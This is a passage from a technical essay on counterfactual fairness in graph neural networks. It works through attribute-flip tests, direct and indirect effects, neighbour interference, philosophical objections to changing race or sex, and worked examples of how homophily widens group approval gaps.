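Kusner and colleagues use the same arithmetic in their example of the insurer and the red cars. They show that an ordinary linear regression yields the fair predictor on its own if it includes the sensitive attribute. Suppose that the two groups are the same size, u has a variance of 1, and the outcome is u. A regression on x and s gives exactly x − 2s. A regression on x alone gives x a weight of 0.5, so deleting s makes the model unfair: a person's score would differ by 1 between the two groups, although the outcome doesn't depend on group.

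### Models that never read the attribute

Under fairness through unawareness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use the protected attribute. A graph model meets this definition if its inputs exclude the attribute of the applicant and of everyone else. Flipping s then cannot change the model's prediction, so the unfairness score is exactly zero, however strongly x and A depend on s.

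In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a city wants to predict crime to allocate police. Its training data record each resident's neighbourhood and race, and whether police have arrested them. Segregated housing makes neighbourhood depend on race, and neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests, even if people of every race break the law equally often. A model that uses only the neighbourhood passes the flip test. But if a resident had been of another race, they might well have lived elsewhere and received a different score. Kusner and colleagues would instead infer the background factors, including policing practices, and base predictions on those.

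In *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (2024), Wang, Gu and colleagues make the same point about a loan network, where postal codes can still indicate race after a lender has removed it from the records.

The definition NIFTY adopts obscures this difference. Agarwal and colleagues first describe counterfactual fairness as requiring representations to be independent of the sensitive attribute, but their formal definition requires only flip invariance. The predictor x meets the formal definition. But if u has the same distribution in both groups, members of group 1 score 2 points higher on average, so x is not independent of s.

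### What the flip measures

The flip does measure something definite, namely the direct effect of the attribute on the prediction. Write M for the trained model, and x′ and A′ for the features and links that the person would have had with the value s′. The full change in her prediction splits into two parts:

M(s′, x′, A′) − M(s, x, A) = [ M(s′, x, A) − M(s, x, A) ] + [ M(s′, x′, A′) − M(s′, x, A) ]

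The first bracket is the direct effect, which is what the flip computes. The second is the indirect effect, which passes through features and links. For the predictor x − 2s in the example above, the direct effect is 5 − 3 = 2 and the indirect effect is 3 − 5 = −2, so the two cancel. For the predictor x, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is −2.

Measuring the direct effect requires no causal model, because the developer can run M on any input, and x and A are the person's actual data. Only the indirect effect requires knowing what else a different attribute value would have changed.

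*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) illustrates the difference with a common example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. The controlled direct effect compares the results for applicants whose forms give their sex as male or female, supposing that everyone applied to the same department, say mathematics. The natural direct effect leaves each applicant in the department they chose and changes only the sex on the form, as a flip does.

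Whether the direct effect is the right target depends on which influences count as unfair. Someone who thinks applicants' choice of department is their own business will want to hold it fixed. This view has legal support. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) quotes a passage from Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, that describes the central question in an employment discrimination case as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Flipping a record makes almost the same comparison, because it changes the sensitive attribute and leaves everything else fixed.

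Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the passage is at best an incomplete account of US law. The main federal statute on employment discrimination also covers cases where race was one motivating factor among others. Such a rule might cover a score that drops a few points because of an applicant's race but stays above the approval threshold. NIFTY's unfairness score counts only changes of label, so it does not include such a drop.

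Niki Kilbertus, Silvia Chiappa and others have developed fairness criteria that fall between the direct effect and the full counterfactual, letting the modeller accept some causal paths and reject others. Chiappa calls hers path-specific counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues also describe such variants as desirable in some settings. Take the group 0 applicant with an income of 34, who would have earned 44 in group 1. A lender might let group affect the decision through her income, since she would repay the loan from it, but not through her friendships. The test would then recompute her friends and leave her income unchanged.

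| Effects the lender accepts | Group | Income | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through income and through friends (the flip) | 1 | 34 | Actual |
| Through income only | 1 | 34 | Recomputed |
| Through friends only | 1 | 44 | Actual |
| Neither (the full counterfactual) | 1 | 44 | Recomputed |

The flip is thus the correct test for someone who accepts every effect that passes through features and links. This is a strong view about a friendship graph in a segregated society. The intermediate rows instead require a causal model for each path the lender rejects.

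In *Fairness on Principal Stratum*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) change which people the criterion protects rather than which causal paths it covers. They argue that a college should not treat applicants with a leg disability differently, but that someone selecting runners may naturally consider the disability. Their criterion requires counterfactual fairness only for individuals whose attribute has no causal effect on their own outcome. In lending, these would be people who would repay in either group, or default in either group. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so Li and colleagues derive statistical bounds and then adjust as few decisions as possible. The criterion does not protect someone who would default only because prejudice left her without a job, whereas Kusner and colleagues designed theirs with such people in mind.

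Even if the direct effect is the right target, there is little reason to train a model to remove it, because dropping the attribute column eliminates it completely. The flip is more useful as an audit. A regulator who can query a lender's model but not retrain it could submit pairs of records that differ only in s and compare the outputs. A difference would prove that the model uses s, though possibly to correct for a disadvantage, as in x − 2s.

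### When the attribute has causes of its own

Methods that compute counterfactuals usually assume that the sensitive attribute is exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes it. Ma and colleagues assume this, and Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to share no unmeasured causes with the outcome. This is plausible for sex at birth but less so for marital status, religion or citizenship, which depend partly on circumstances that also shape people's incomes and friendships.

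A shared cause of s and x can make x differ between groups even when s has no effect on x. Suppose that 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 grew up in a city, and that a city childhood adds 3 to x while s adds nothing. Average x is then 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 higher in group 1. A modeller without data on childhoods would fit x = 1.8s + u and wrongly subtract 1.8 to estimate a group 1 member's x in group 0. Flipping s alone leaves x unchanged, which is correct here because s has no effect on x.

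So the flip can be valid even when there are unmeasured shared causes. The assumption that there are none matters for testing the flip against data or replacing it with computed counterfactuals, because a difference between groups may come from an effect of s, from a shared cause, or from both. Whether s and income are correlated is therefore not enough to determine whether the flip is valid.

Ceragioli and Primiero allow for attributes that have causes. They cut the arrows into the attribute, keep its causes as they were, and predict only from variables it does not affect. In their example, a classifier gives a 60% chance of a loan to a married man with a PhD, a score of 1100 on the SAT (a US college admissions test), an income of 65,000 and five years of work experience. To find out how it would have treated him if he had been divorced, they keep his gender, degree and test score but drop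 his income and experience, which marital status may have affected. The classifier again gives 60%, so it passes their fairness test.

This procedure needs a causal diagram but no equations. However, it loses information. If x = 2s + u, dropping x leaves nothing to predict from, even though x − 2s is a perfectly fair predictor. The classifier must also accept records with missing fields.

Counterfactual fairness allows a model to use the causes of the sensitive attribute s, because changing s does not change them. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's race. They argue that if using it seems wrong, the mother's race should be a protected attribute too. In a graph of people, the mother may be a node linked to her child, so even a model that doesn't read the child's race can use the mother's.

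Links can also cause a sensitive attribute. Someone may adopt a religion because her friends practise it, and changing her religion would not undo those friendships. Another person may have met her friends through her place of worship. A single snapshot of the network shows the same pattern of links in both cases, but flipping religion while keeping the links fixed is correct only in the first.

### When the attribute is missing or private

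NIFTY and most of its successors assume that the dataset records the sensitive attribute for everyone. Many lenders do not collect it, and some are not allowed to. Wang, Gu and colleagues cite the strict conditions that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets for collecting and using protected data.

When a binary sensitive attribute is missing from an applicant's record, a network can still be trained with flipped records. The two copies of the record are (s = 0, x) and (s = 1, x), whichever is real, so the network can learn to treat them alike without anyone knowing her group. If it succeeds, either value of s gives the same prediction.

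A computed counterfactual depends on the true value of the sensitive attribute. In the model x = 2s + u, where s is the group and u is noise, someone with x = 5 has a counterfactual of 3 if she belongs to group 1. If she belongs to group 0, her noise is 5 and her counterfactual is 7. A wrong guess about her group therefore moves the feature in the wrong direction.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfacual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks*, consider networks in which only some users disclose the sensitive attribute. Their method, PCFGR, trains an estimator on those users and uses it to fill in the value for everyone else before generating counterfactuals. Such an estimator relies on typical differences between groups, so its errors are likely to fall on people who are unlike the rest of their group. It will probably assign a 0 to someone in group 1 whose income and friends are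 typical of group 0. People who disclose the attribute may also differ from those who don't, and the estimator may then be less accurate for the people whose values it has to fill in.

A second version of PCFGR protects the people who disclose their group by using local differential privacy, which randomly changes some answers before anyone collects them. For instance, each person might report their true group with probability 0.75 and the other group otherwise. Nobody can then be sure of any one person's group, but the estimator can allow for the noise because its rate is known. If the estimator gives someone a 0.9 probability of belonging to group 1, the probability that she reported group 1 is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. Training compares this 0.70 with her reported answer, a technique called forward correction.

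Fairwos, a method by Wang, Gu and colleagues, uses no sensitive attribute in training. It first trains an encoder to predict the label from the remaining features and the links. It then treats each entry of the encoder's output vector as a "pseudo-sensitive" attribute, on the assumption that race can influence the prediction only through such entries. For each entry, Fairwos looks for real people with the same label but different values, and trains the network to give them similar representations. This avoids altering the entry, which might produce an unrealistic person. Entries with more influence on the representations get larger weights.

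This procedure does not distinguish an entry that stands for race from one that stands for, say, a steady job. Invariance to both may reduce bias, but it does not establish what would have happened if a person's race had been different. Checking the result also requires the sensitive attribute, which training did not use, because Fairwos's two fairness measures are gaps between groups and can't be computed without knowing who belongs to which group.

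### Can race or sex change while everything else stays the same?

Every method so far starts by setting s to a new value. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that this step makes sense for race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the standard causal model of discrimination is wrong because it treats race as something one could change while keeping the rest of the person the same.

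Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct the objection at modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram is a separate mechanism that one could change without disturbing the others. A diagram of Berkeley admissions with an arrow from sex to department implies that removing the arrow would leave the meaning of sex and its other effects unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann disagree, arguing that part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people expect and encourage women to pursue some subjects and not others. On their view, these patterns partly constitute the category, as two hydrogen atoms partly constitute a water molecule. Removing one of the atoms leaves a hydroxide ion, which is no longer water and so can't show how water would behave without that atom.

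Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection. If modularity held, all Catholics could attend synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what Catholicism is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a person can be Catholic and never attend Mass, but they argue that Catholicism as a category is partly defined by Mass, which in turn gets its significance from being Catholic.

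They also argue that the "effects" make discrimination a distinct kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and unkind, but this is a different wrong from rejecting women because earlobes have no wider social meaning. If people with attached earlobes faced lower expectations throughout society, rejecting them would become discrimination in the usual sense. On this view, a direct effect of sex that excludes all of these social patterns would be no more troubling than a direct effect of earlobes.

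Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by examining theories of race. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power relations created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary such a category separately from those relations. The remaining view, that race is a biological trait of individuals, would in principle allow race to change on its own, but they reject it as scientifically outdated. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on a theory of race that its supporters would not want to defend.

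The critics describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race and assuming that everything else about her stays the same. That describes the flip better than it describes the method of Kusner and colleagues, which recomputes everything downstream of race. The rest of their objection applies to both methods, because the recomputation also begins by setting race to a new value.

The objection is especially strong for graphs, where the links may be part of the category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example can be adapted to a network that joins people who worship together. Suppose a flip changes one person's religion from Catholic to Jewish but keeps all her links to fellow parishioners. If belonging to a parish is part of being Catholic, the flip has changed her label but left much of her religion in place. Recomputing the links doesn't solve the problem, because a causal model would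 represent them as effects of the label rather than as part of the religion. The distinction between direct and indirect effects also fails, since some of the "indirect" effects would belong to the attribute itself.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) takes a sharper example from earlier work by Kohler-Hausmann and two co-authors, in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to the same man, he would have kept his job, which suggests discrimination by sex. If he had been a woman married to a woman, he would still have lost it, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. Neither counterfactual is more accurate, and choosing between them requires a view on what the category of sex includes and why the law protects it. In a graph that records marriages as links, flipping the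 man's sex leaves his link to his husband unchanged, so it always produces the first counterfactual.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to keep formal models. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a category, which people could then use to debate which uses of it are unfair. Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions for developers to answer before using counterfactuals, including which theory of race they have adopted, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. Neither proposal includes a procedure for training a network.

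### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a causal model can represent an intervention even if nobody can carry it out, a position Hu and Kohler-Hausmann attribute to Pearl. They answer that the difficulty is conceptual, because after the change the object would be a different one with unknown effects.

A more common reply is to replace race with the perception of race. This is now the predominant view in the causal inference literature, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), and researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating people differently because of their race. Kusner and colleagues rely on a version of this reply. Kasirzadeh and Smart respond that perceiving someone's race presupposes a view of what race is, and that there are several such views.

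Perception also accounts for only some of the effects of a sensitive attribute, as Weinberger points out. It can explain what happens when an employer reads an application, but this employer's perception did not cause the candidate's earlier lack of opportunities. In the loan network, changing what the lender perceives cannot raise the applicant's income from 34 to 44. The reply therefore supports a measure of direct effects but not the full counterfactual.

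Weinberger's own account starts from experiments that already work, such as a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés with names that sounded either black or white, and measured who got a callback. Weinberger argues that this manipulates a signal of race, not race itself. The researchers changed the name to one that the applicant would plausibly have had if she were of the other race, so a difference in callbacks reveals an effect of race. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were more common among black Americans, because people in a survey did not perceive them as black names. The method is compatible with the view that race is a social construct, since the signal only has to track how society classifies people.

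The method works if the signals are few and separable. It failed in a play that restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with a man in Hillary Clinton's role and a woman in Donald Trump's, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction doesn't rule out sexism, because people judge a smile differently in a man and a woman. A fair test would have had to change the smile too, and perhaps many other gestures. As the list of signals grows, Weinberger writes, it becomes hard to distinguish the question of how Clinton would have fared as a man from the question of how society treats male and female politicians. He places real cases on a spectrum between the résumé and the debate.

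He also explains why giving up on such tests would do harm. If nobody could distinguish changing a person's race from changing everything about her, the law could not distinguish an employer who rejects her because of her race from one who simply dislikes her.

Like the résumé study, a flip changes one recorded signal and keeps the rest. But Weinberger notes that the résumé study would have failed if employers could have inferred race from an applicant's neighbourhood or college. A GNN usually has similar information, especially from the applicant's friends. Weinberger's defence therefore applies to a flip test of a model that has no other access to the attribute, and it weakens as the features and links reveal more about that attribute. He also excludes decisions based on indirect proxies, which he considers more complicated than the cases his account covers. One example is redlining, in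 which lenders treat postal codes with many minority residents differently.

The objection does not rule out one narrow use of the flip. The attribute column contains a number, which a developer can change without settling what race or sex is. If the output stays the same, the model does not depend on that entry for that record. Anyone can verify this without a causal model or a theory of social categories, but both are needed to claim that the model would have treated the person the same way had she been of another race.

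## Whose attribute should be changed: one person's, the neighbours' or everyone's?

Changing only a loan applicant's own sensitive attribute can miss discrimination based on her friends' attributes. For example, a lender could ignore her race but score her by the race of the people she knows. Researchers have therefore tried wider changes that cover her neighbours or the whole graph, but these can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same model is fair.

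### Interference

Interference means that one person's outcome depends on what happens to other people. For example, someone's risk of flu can depend on whether their friends have been vaccinated. Causal analysis usually rules out interference with the stable unit treatment value assumption, under which a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment (*Experimenting with Networks*, 2025). In fairness problems, the "treatment" is the sensitive attribute.

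Kusner and colleagues stress that counterfactual fairness is an individual-level definition, and it has no term for anyone else's sensitive attribute. It doesn't need one if no row of the data affects another, but on a graph, other people's attributes can affect a prediction through the data or the model.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, describe the effect on the data with a borrower whose repayment depends partly on the experiences of friends and family. In their causal model, a person's features depend on the attributes of everyone within k links:

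xᵢ = f( sᵢ, {sⱼ : j within k links of i}, uᵢ )

If members of group 1 hear about better jobs and tell their friends, an applicant's income depends partly on which group her friends belong to. A GNN could also mix her friends' recorded attributes into her representation, even if her friends had no influence on her income or repayment. Deleting the attribute column removes only this second influence.

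Interference can also come from policies. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018), a decision-maker's intervention on one person may change the outcomes of others, while each person's protected attribute stays fixed.

### The versions in use

| Version | What changes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| One node | The person's own s | NIFTY's definition of fairness |
| Neighbours | The s of people around her, set at random | GEAR, which also changes her own s separately |
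| Everyone, flipped | Every s becomes 1 − s | NIFTY's training, as later papers describe it |
| Everyone, same value | Every s becomes 0, then every s becomes 1 | Dai and colleagues' definition of fairness |

Ma and colleagues propose a training method called GEAR. Unlike NIFTY, it also uses a generator to recompute features and links after each change.

Agarwal and colleagues state NIFTY's definition of fairness, Theorem 2 and the unfairness score for a flip of one person's attribute. In an earlier workshop version, they illustrate the method with a graph of six people in which only one person's attribute changes. But Dong and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Obando Valdivia and colleagues all describe NIFTY as flipping every node's attribute. The original paper can also be read this way, because it creates an altered counterpart of every node and puts all the counterparts into one augmented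 graph. The instructions that Agarwal and colleagues published with their code name one script for training and evaluation but don't specify how many nodes a flip covers.

The difference affects what the published scores mean. If the evaluation also flips everyone's recorded gender at once, a bank client's label may change because of her neighbours' gender rather than her own.

One plausible reason for flipping everyone's attribute at once is that it takes less computation. On the Recidivism graph, flipping one defendant at a time would generally take 18,876 altered graphs per training round. With a single-layer encoder like NIFTY's, however, one pass can give the result of every one-node flip if the developer uses the flipped values in the term for each node's own vector and the original values in the term for its neighbours.

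### A one-layer example

Suppose a model computes

zᵢ = a·sᵢ + b·mᵢ

where mᵢ is the mean of the neighbours' s, i.e. the share of them who belong to group 1. The weight a measures how much the model uses the applicant's own group, and b how much it uses her friends' groups.

Flipping only her attribute raises or lowers z by a, whatever the value of b. A lender with a = 0 and b = 1 therefore passes this test for every applicant. But if h is 0.9 in both groups, the average score is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0.

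Flipping everyone changes her friends' attributes too. If she belongs to group 0 and a share h of her friends do as well, m goes from 1 − h to h. Her own s rises by 1 and m rises by 2h − 1, so z changes by

a + b·(2h − 1)

For someone in group 1, the change has the same size and the opposite sign. If her friends are evenly split between the groups, h is 0.5 and b has no effect on the change. If they all share her group, h is 1 and the change is a + b, which is zero when b = −a.

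Setting everyone's attribute to 0 gives z = 0, and setting everyone's to 1 gives z = a + b. The difference is a + b for every person, regardless of who their friends are.

The table gives the change in z for an applicant in group 0.

| Weights | Flip her alone | Flip everyone, friends evenly split | Flip everyone, friends all in her group | Everyone 0, then everyone 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
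| a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who knew the model had this form could find both weights with two queries. Flipping the applicant's attribute gives a, and moving one of her four friends from group 0 to group 1 gives b/4. Randomly changing the neighbours' attributes, as in GEAR, usually exposes b as well. If her four friends are evenly split between the groups, a random draw leaves the split unchanged with probability 6/16, so a few draws are normally enough.

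The blind spots of the all-node flip are less serious in training than for a single applicant, because a graph contains people with different values of h. If a + b·(2h − 1) is zero at two different values of h, then a and b must both be zero. Training on the all-node flip therefore discourages the use of friends' attributes, provided that h varies. Setting everyone to the same value lacks this safeguard, because a model with b = −a passes for everyone in the graph even though it scores people by a·(s − m), the difference between them and their friends.

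Even when h varies between nodes, changing everyone's attribute can't expose a model that uses h as the score, which would penalise people for having friends in the other group. Flipping every node leaves every h the same, because two friends from the same group are still in the same group. Setting everyone to one value makes h equal to 1, whichever value is chosen. The model therefore passes both tests at every node. Flipping only one node changes its h to 1 − h, which exposes the model unless that node's friends are evenly split. A GNN that averages over neighbours could learn such a score, because h = 1 − |s − m| and a layer with two units can compute the absolute value.

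The same symmetry sometimes makes the all-node flip more realistic than the one-node flip. In the earlier friendship example, a link depended only on a random number and on whether two people shared a group. Flipping everyone's attribute changes neither, so the existing links are exactly the counterfactual ones. This works only if the two groups form friendships at the same rates, and the flip doesn't correct incomes that depend on s.

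Dai and colleagues set everyone to the same value so that people's neighbourhoods differ only in the pattern of links, which makes the effect of the attribute easier to estimate. Their definition requires the average prediction to be the same whichever value everyone is given, so a rise for one person can offset a fall for another. The comparison is also hard to interpret. If members of group 1 earn more because employers prefer them to members of group 0, it is unclear what they would earn in a society without group 0.

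### All possible assignments

Ma and colleagues avoid choosing among these versions by requiring fairness under all of them. An assignment is a list of n values, one for each person in the graph. Write zᵢ(s′) for the representation of person i after setting everyone's attributes to the assignment s′ and recomputing features and links. An encoder satisfies graph counterfactual fairness if, for every node i,

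P( zᵢ(s′) | X, A ) = P( zᵢ(s″) | X, A )

for all pairs of assignments s′ and s″ in {0, 1}ⁿ. Both sides condition on the features and links of the actual graph. If s′ and s″ differ only in person i's value, this is a one-node change. If they differ everywhere, it is an all-node flip. In the one-layer example, where there are no other features to recompute, only a = b = 0 satisfies the definition. The score based on h fails it.

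Nobody can check every assignment of a binary sensitive attribute on a real graph. An applicant and four friends have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, but the 18,876 defendants in the Recidivism graph have 2¹⁸⁸⁷⁶, a number with 5,683 digits. Ma and colleagues instead set the attribute to 1 for 0%, 50% or 100% of the nodes, chosen at random, and to 0 for the rest. They then recompute the graph from an assumed causal model and estimate the counterfactual discrepancy, δCF, as the average share of nodes whose predicted label changes.

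The 50% case covers some of what the uniform settings miss. With b = −a and four friends, z is zero when everyone has the same value, but a random half-and-half assignment makes it nonzero for about 15 people in 16. For well-connected people, however, a random assignment produces neighbourhoods that are close to evenly split. Suppose a rule treats members of group 0 more harshly if at least 80% of their neighbours belong to group 1. A defendant with 34 links, the average in this graph, would have such a neighbourhood about once in 10,000 draws, so the rule would almost certainly go unnoticed.

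An extra assumption can reduce the number of cases. *Policy Targeting under Network Interference* (2019) assumes that interactions are anonymous, meaning that a person's outcome may depend on the number or share of their direct neighbours who are treated, but not on which ones. Applied to a binary attribute, this assumption gives someone with 19 neighbours 40 cases (20 possible shares times two values of their own attribute) instead of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

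The assumption often fails. *Spillover Effects under Network Interference When Neighbours' Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (2026) gives an example of a person with two neighbours whose recorded features are identical. Treating either neighbour makes the treated share one half, but the person's outcome depends on which one is treated, because the two respond differently to treatment. A GCN also breaks the assumption because it weights each neighbour by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of links the person and the neighbour have. If an applicant has four links, a friend who also has four gets a weight of 0.25, and a friend with 100 gets 0.05. Changing the first friend's race can therefore affect the applicant's score five times as much as changing the second's.

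### What a small neighbourhood assumes

GEAR limits the problem by giving each person a subgraph of 20 people, including herself. It picks the others by personalised PageRank, which scores how often a random walk that keeps returning to her would visit each person. The other 19 people still have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible assignments of the sensitive attribute, and GEAR samples two. Ma and colleagues assume that each person depends little on anyone outside the subgraph.

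Other work on interference uses similar limits. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) assumes that only a person's own treatment and that of her direct neighbours matter, but allows each neighbour to have a different effect. *COPF* (2026), which covers graphs that change over time, limits interference to a set number of links and a set number of recent rounds. It uses this limit to handle dependence in the data, but addresses only the effect of each case's own exposure, not the effect of changing many exposures at once.

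For a plain flip, a limit on how far away to change attributes can be exact. A two-layer GNN uses nothing from people more than two links away, so if features and links stay fixed, flipping the attributes of people beyond that distance cannot change its output. If features and links respond to the flip, the limit becomes an assumption about how people affect one another. A stranger three links away might affect a friend's friend's income, which a two-layer GNN does use. In the model of *Spillover Effects under Network Interference When Neighbours' Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, everything that affects a person's outcome lies within two links, but this follows from the equations chosen for that model.

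A subgraph of 20 people must even exclude some direct neighbours of a defendant with 34 links. GEAR's prediction for her doesn't use the people left out, so their attributes matter only if they affect the features or links of those inside. Segregation could easily have such an effect, because the racial make-up of a whole district may influence its schools and house prices, and through them the income of someone who knows very few of its residents.

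### Should a neighbour's attribute always be irrelevant?

Ma and colleagues write that it would be a serious ethical issue if the race of an applicant's close contacts affected a bank's decision on her loan. Graph counterfactual fairness applies the same standard to every decision and every sensitive attribute, which is harder to defend. A health service might offer flu vaccines first to people who live with someone over 80. This policy has a good reason to depend on a neighbour's age, but it violates the definition because changing the older person's age would change the decision. The health service would need a narrower criterion that allows this effect but still forbids others, such as an effect of the neighbour's race.

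Nor does the definition require a model to ignore friends' attributes, since it recomputes features before comparing predictions. Suppose that an applicant's income follows

x = 2s + m + u

so that having friends in group 1 raises it. She belongs to group 1, as do three of her four friends, and her u is 3, so x = 2 + 0.75 + 3 = 5.75. The predictor x − 2s − m returns 3 under every assignment, and it needs her friends' attributes to do so. The predictor x − 2s ignores her friends' groups and returns 3.75, but it would return 3 if all her friends had belonged to group 0. A plain flip of her friends' attributes, with x held fixed, would reject the fair predictor and accept the unfair one.

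Removing the influence of neighbours can also reduce accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' synthetic data, the true labels depend partly on the average attribute of each person and their direct neighbours, so the most accurate predictor violates the definition. Whether to accept the lower accuracy depends on why the neighbours matter. If an applicant is more likely to repay because her friends can lend her money in a bad month, the direct cause is their savings, though their race may have affected how much they could save. A lender who counts the applicant's own savings, which her race may also have affected, has to decide whether to count her friends' savings too.

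## What happens when the attribute is correlated with features and links?

A model can ignore the recorded sensitive attribute and still separate the groups if the attribute is correlated with people's other features and links. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, trace three paths from the attribute to a GNN's prediction: through the person's features, through their links, and directly into the representation. Training on flipped attributes blocks only the direct path.

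### One feature and 16 friends

Suppose a lender has applicants from two groups of equal size and a single feature x. Within each group, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is −0.25 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1, so the groups overlap heavily and x predicts group membership poorly. Each applicant has 16 friends, 12 of them from the applicant's own group, so h is 0.75.

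A model that approves everyone with x above 0, midway between the means, approves 59.9% of group 1 and 40.1% of group 0, so ΔSP is about 0.20. If group membership causes the difference in x, belonging to the other group would shift each person's x by 0.5, and 20% of applicants would get a different decision.

Now suppose the model averages x over an applicant's friends and approves if the average is above 0. Someone in group 1 has 12 friends from the group with mean 0.25 and four from the group with mean −0.25, so the expected average is (12 × 0.25 − 4 × 0.25)/16 = 0.125. For group 0 it is −0.125. The gap between the group means has halved, but averaging 16 independent values also divides the standard deviation by 4, from 1 to 0.25. Each mean is now half a standard deviation from the threshold instead of a quarter. The model approves 69.1% of group 1 and 30.9% of group 0, so ΔSP rises to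 about 0.38, even though the model doesn't use the applicant's own record.

Neither model reads anyone's s, so both pass every flip, whether an auditor changes one person's attribute or everyone's.

A GCN also includes the applicant's own x in the average, which gives a ΔSP of 0.41. A second round of averaging over friends widens the gap to about 0.53 if an applicant's friends have no friends in common except the applicant. A table with enough columns can produce the same effect without links. Averaging four independent features of the applicant, each as weakly related to the group as x, gives 0.38, the same as averaging x over the 16 friends.

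### When averaging widens the gap

Write δ for the distance between the group means and σ for the standard deviation within each group. A threshold midway between the means gives

ΔSP = 2Φ( δ / 2σ ) − 1

where Φ(k) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below k standard deviations above its mean. Only the ratio δ/σ matters. Averaging over d friends multiplies δ by 2h − 1, since a share h of the friends pull towards the applicant's own group and a share 1 − h pull the other way. It also divides σ by √d. The ratio therefore changes by a factor of (2h − 1)√d, and the gap widens if

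(2h − 1)√d > 1

In the example the factor is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The table varies the mix of friends and keeps everything else the same.

| Friends from own group (of 16) | (2h − 1)√d | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.68 |

Averaging thus reduces the gap when people have few friends or well-mixed ones. For someone with four friends, three of them from their own group, the factor is exactly 1, so the gap stays the same. With 100 friends, any h above 0.55 widens the gap. An h below 0.5 can also widen it, but in the other direction. If only four of the 16 friends came from the applicant's own group, ΔSP would again be 0.38, but group 0 would have the higher approval rate.

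The condition in *FMP* is the square of this one, with each person counted among their own neighbours. *FMP* simulated graphs of up to 10,000 people, with features drawn from two overlapping normal distributions, and measured how much one round of message passing changed the parity gap. The gap generally grew with homophily, link density and graph size. Size has this effect because, at a fixed density, people in a larger graph have more neighbours.

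The threshold is much lower if a layer keeps the person's own vector at full weight and adds the neighbours' average to it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *FairSIN* that such a layer makes the group easier to identify whenever same-group neighbours are more likely than others. Their proof concerns the expected difference between the score for the true group and the score for the other. When the noise that the neighbours add is included, the ratio δ/σ in the example changes by a factor of 2h / √(1 + 1/d). With 16 friends, the ratio grows once h exceeds about 0.515, whereas plain averaging requires h above 0.625.

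### Measures that look at the means

The amplification is easy to miss if you look only at the distance between group means. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proves that one layer multiplies this distance by 2h − 1, and concludes that bias falls as homophily falls. The proof also shows that the variance shrinks as the number of neighbours grows, but the conclusion doesn't account for this.

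Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *EDITS*, measure "structural bias" as the average distance between the two groups' feature distributions after propagation through the links. For two normal distributions with the same spread, this is the distance between their means. In the example, this distance falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one round of averaging, while ΔSP nearly doubles.

A more recent paper, *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026), bounds the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities by the sum of two terms, one for the distance between the means and one for the spread within each group. Averaging reduces both terms. If the example's model turned its score into a probability with a logistic function of weight 1, the gap in average probability would fall from about 0.10 to 0.06. But training can produce a different weight. Multiplying the friends' average by 4 restores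 the original spread, and the gap is then about 0.20.

### When links depend on features too

The condition assumes that links depend only on group. Homophily can only amplify an existing difference, so if δ is zero, no amount of homophily creates a gap. Dong, Liu and colleagues illustrate both points with two artificial graphs of 500 men and 500 women.

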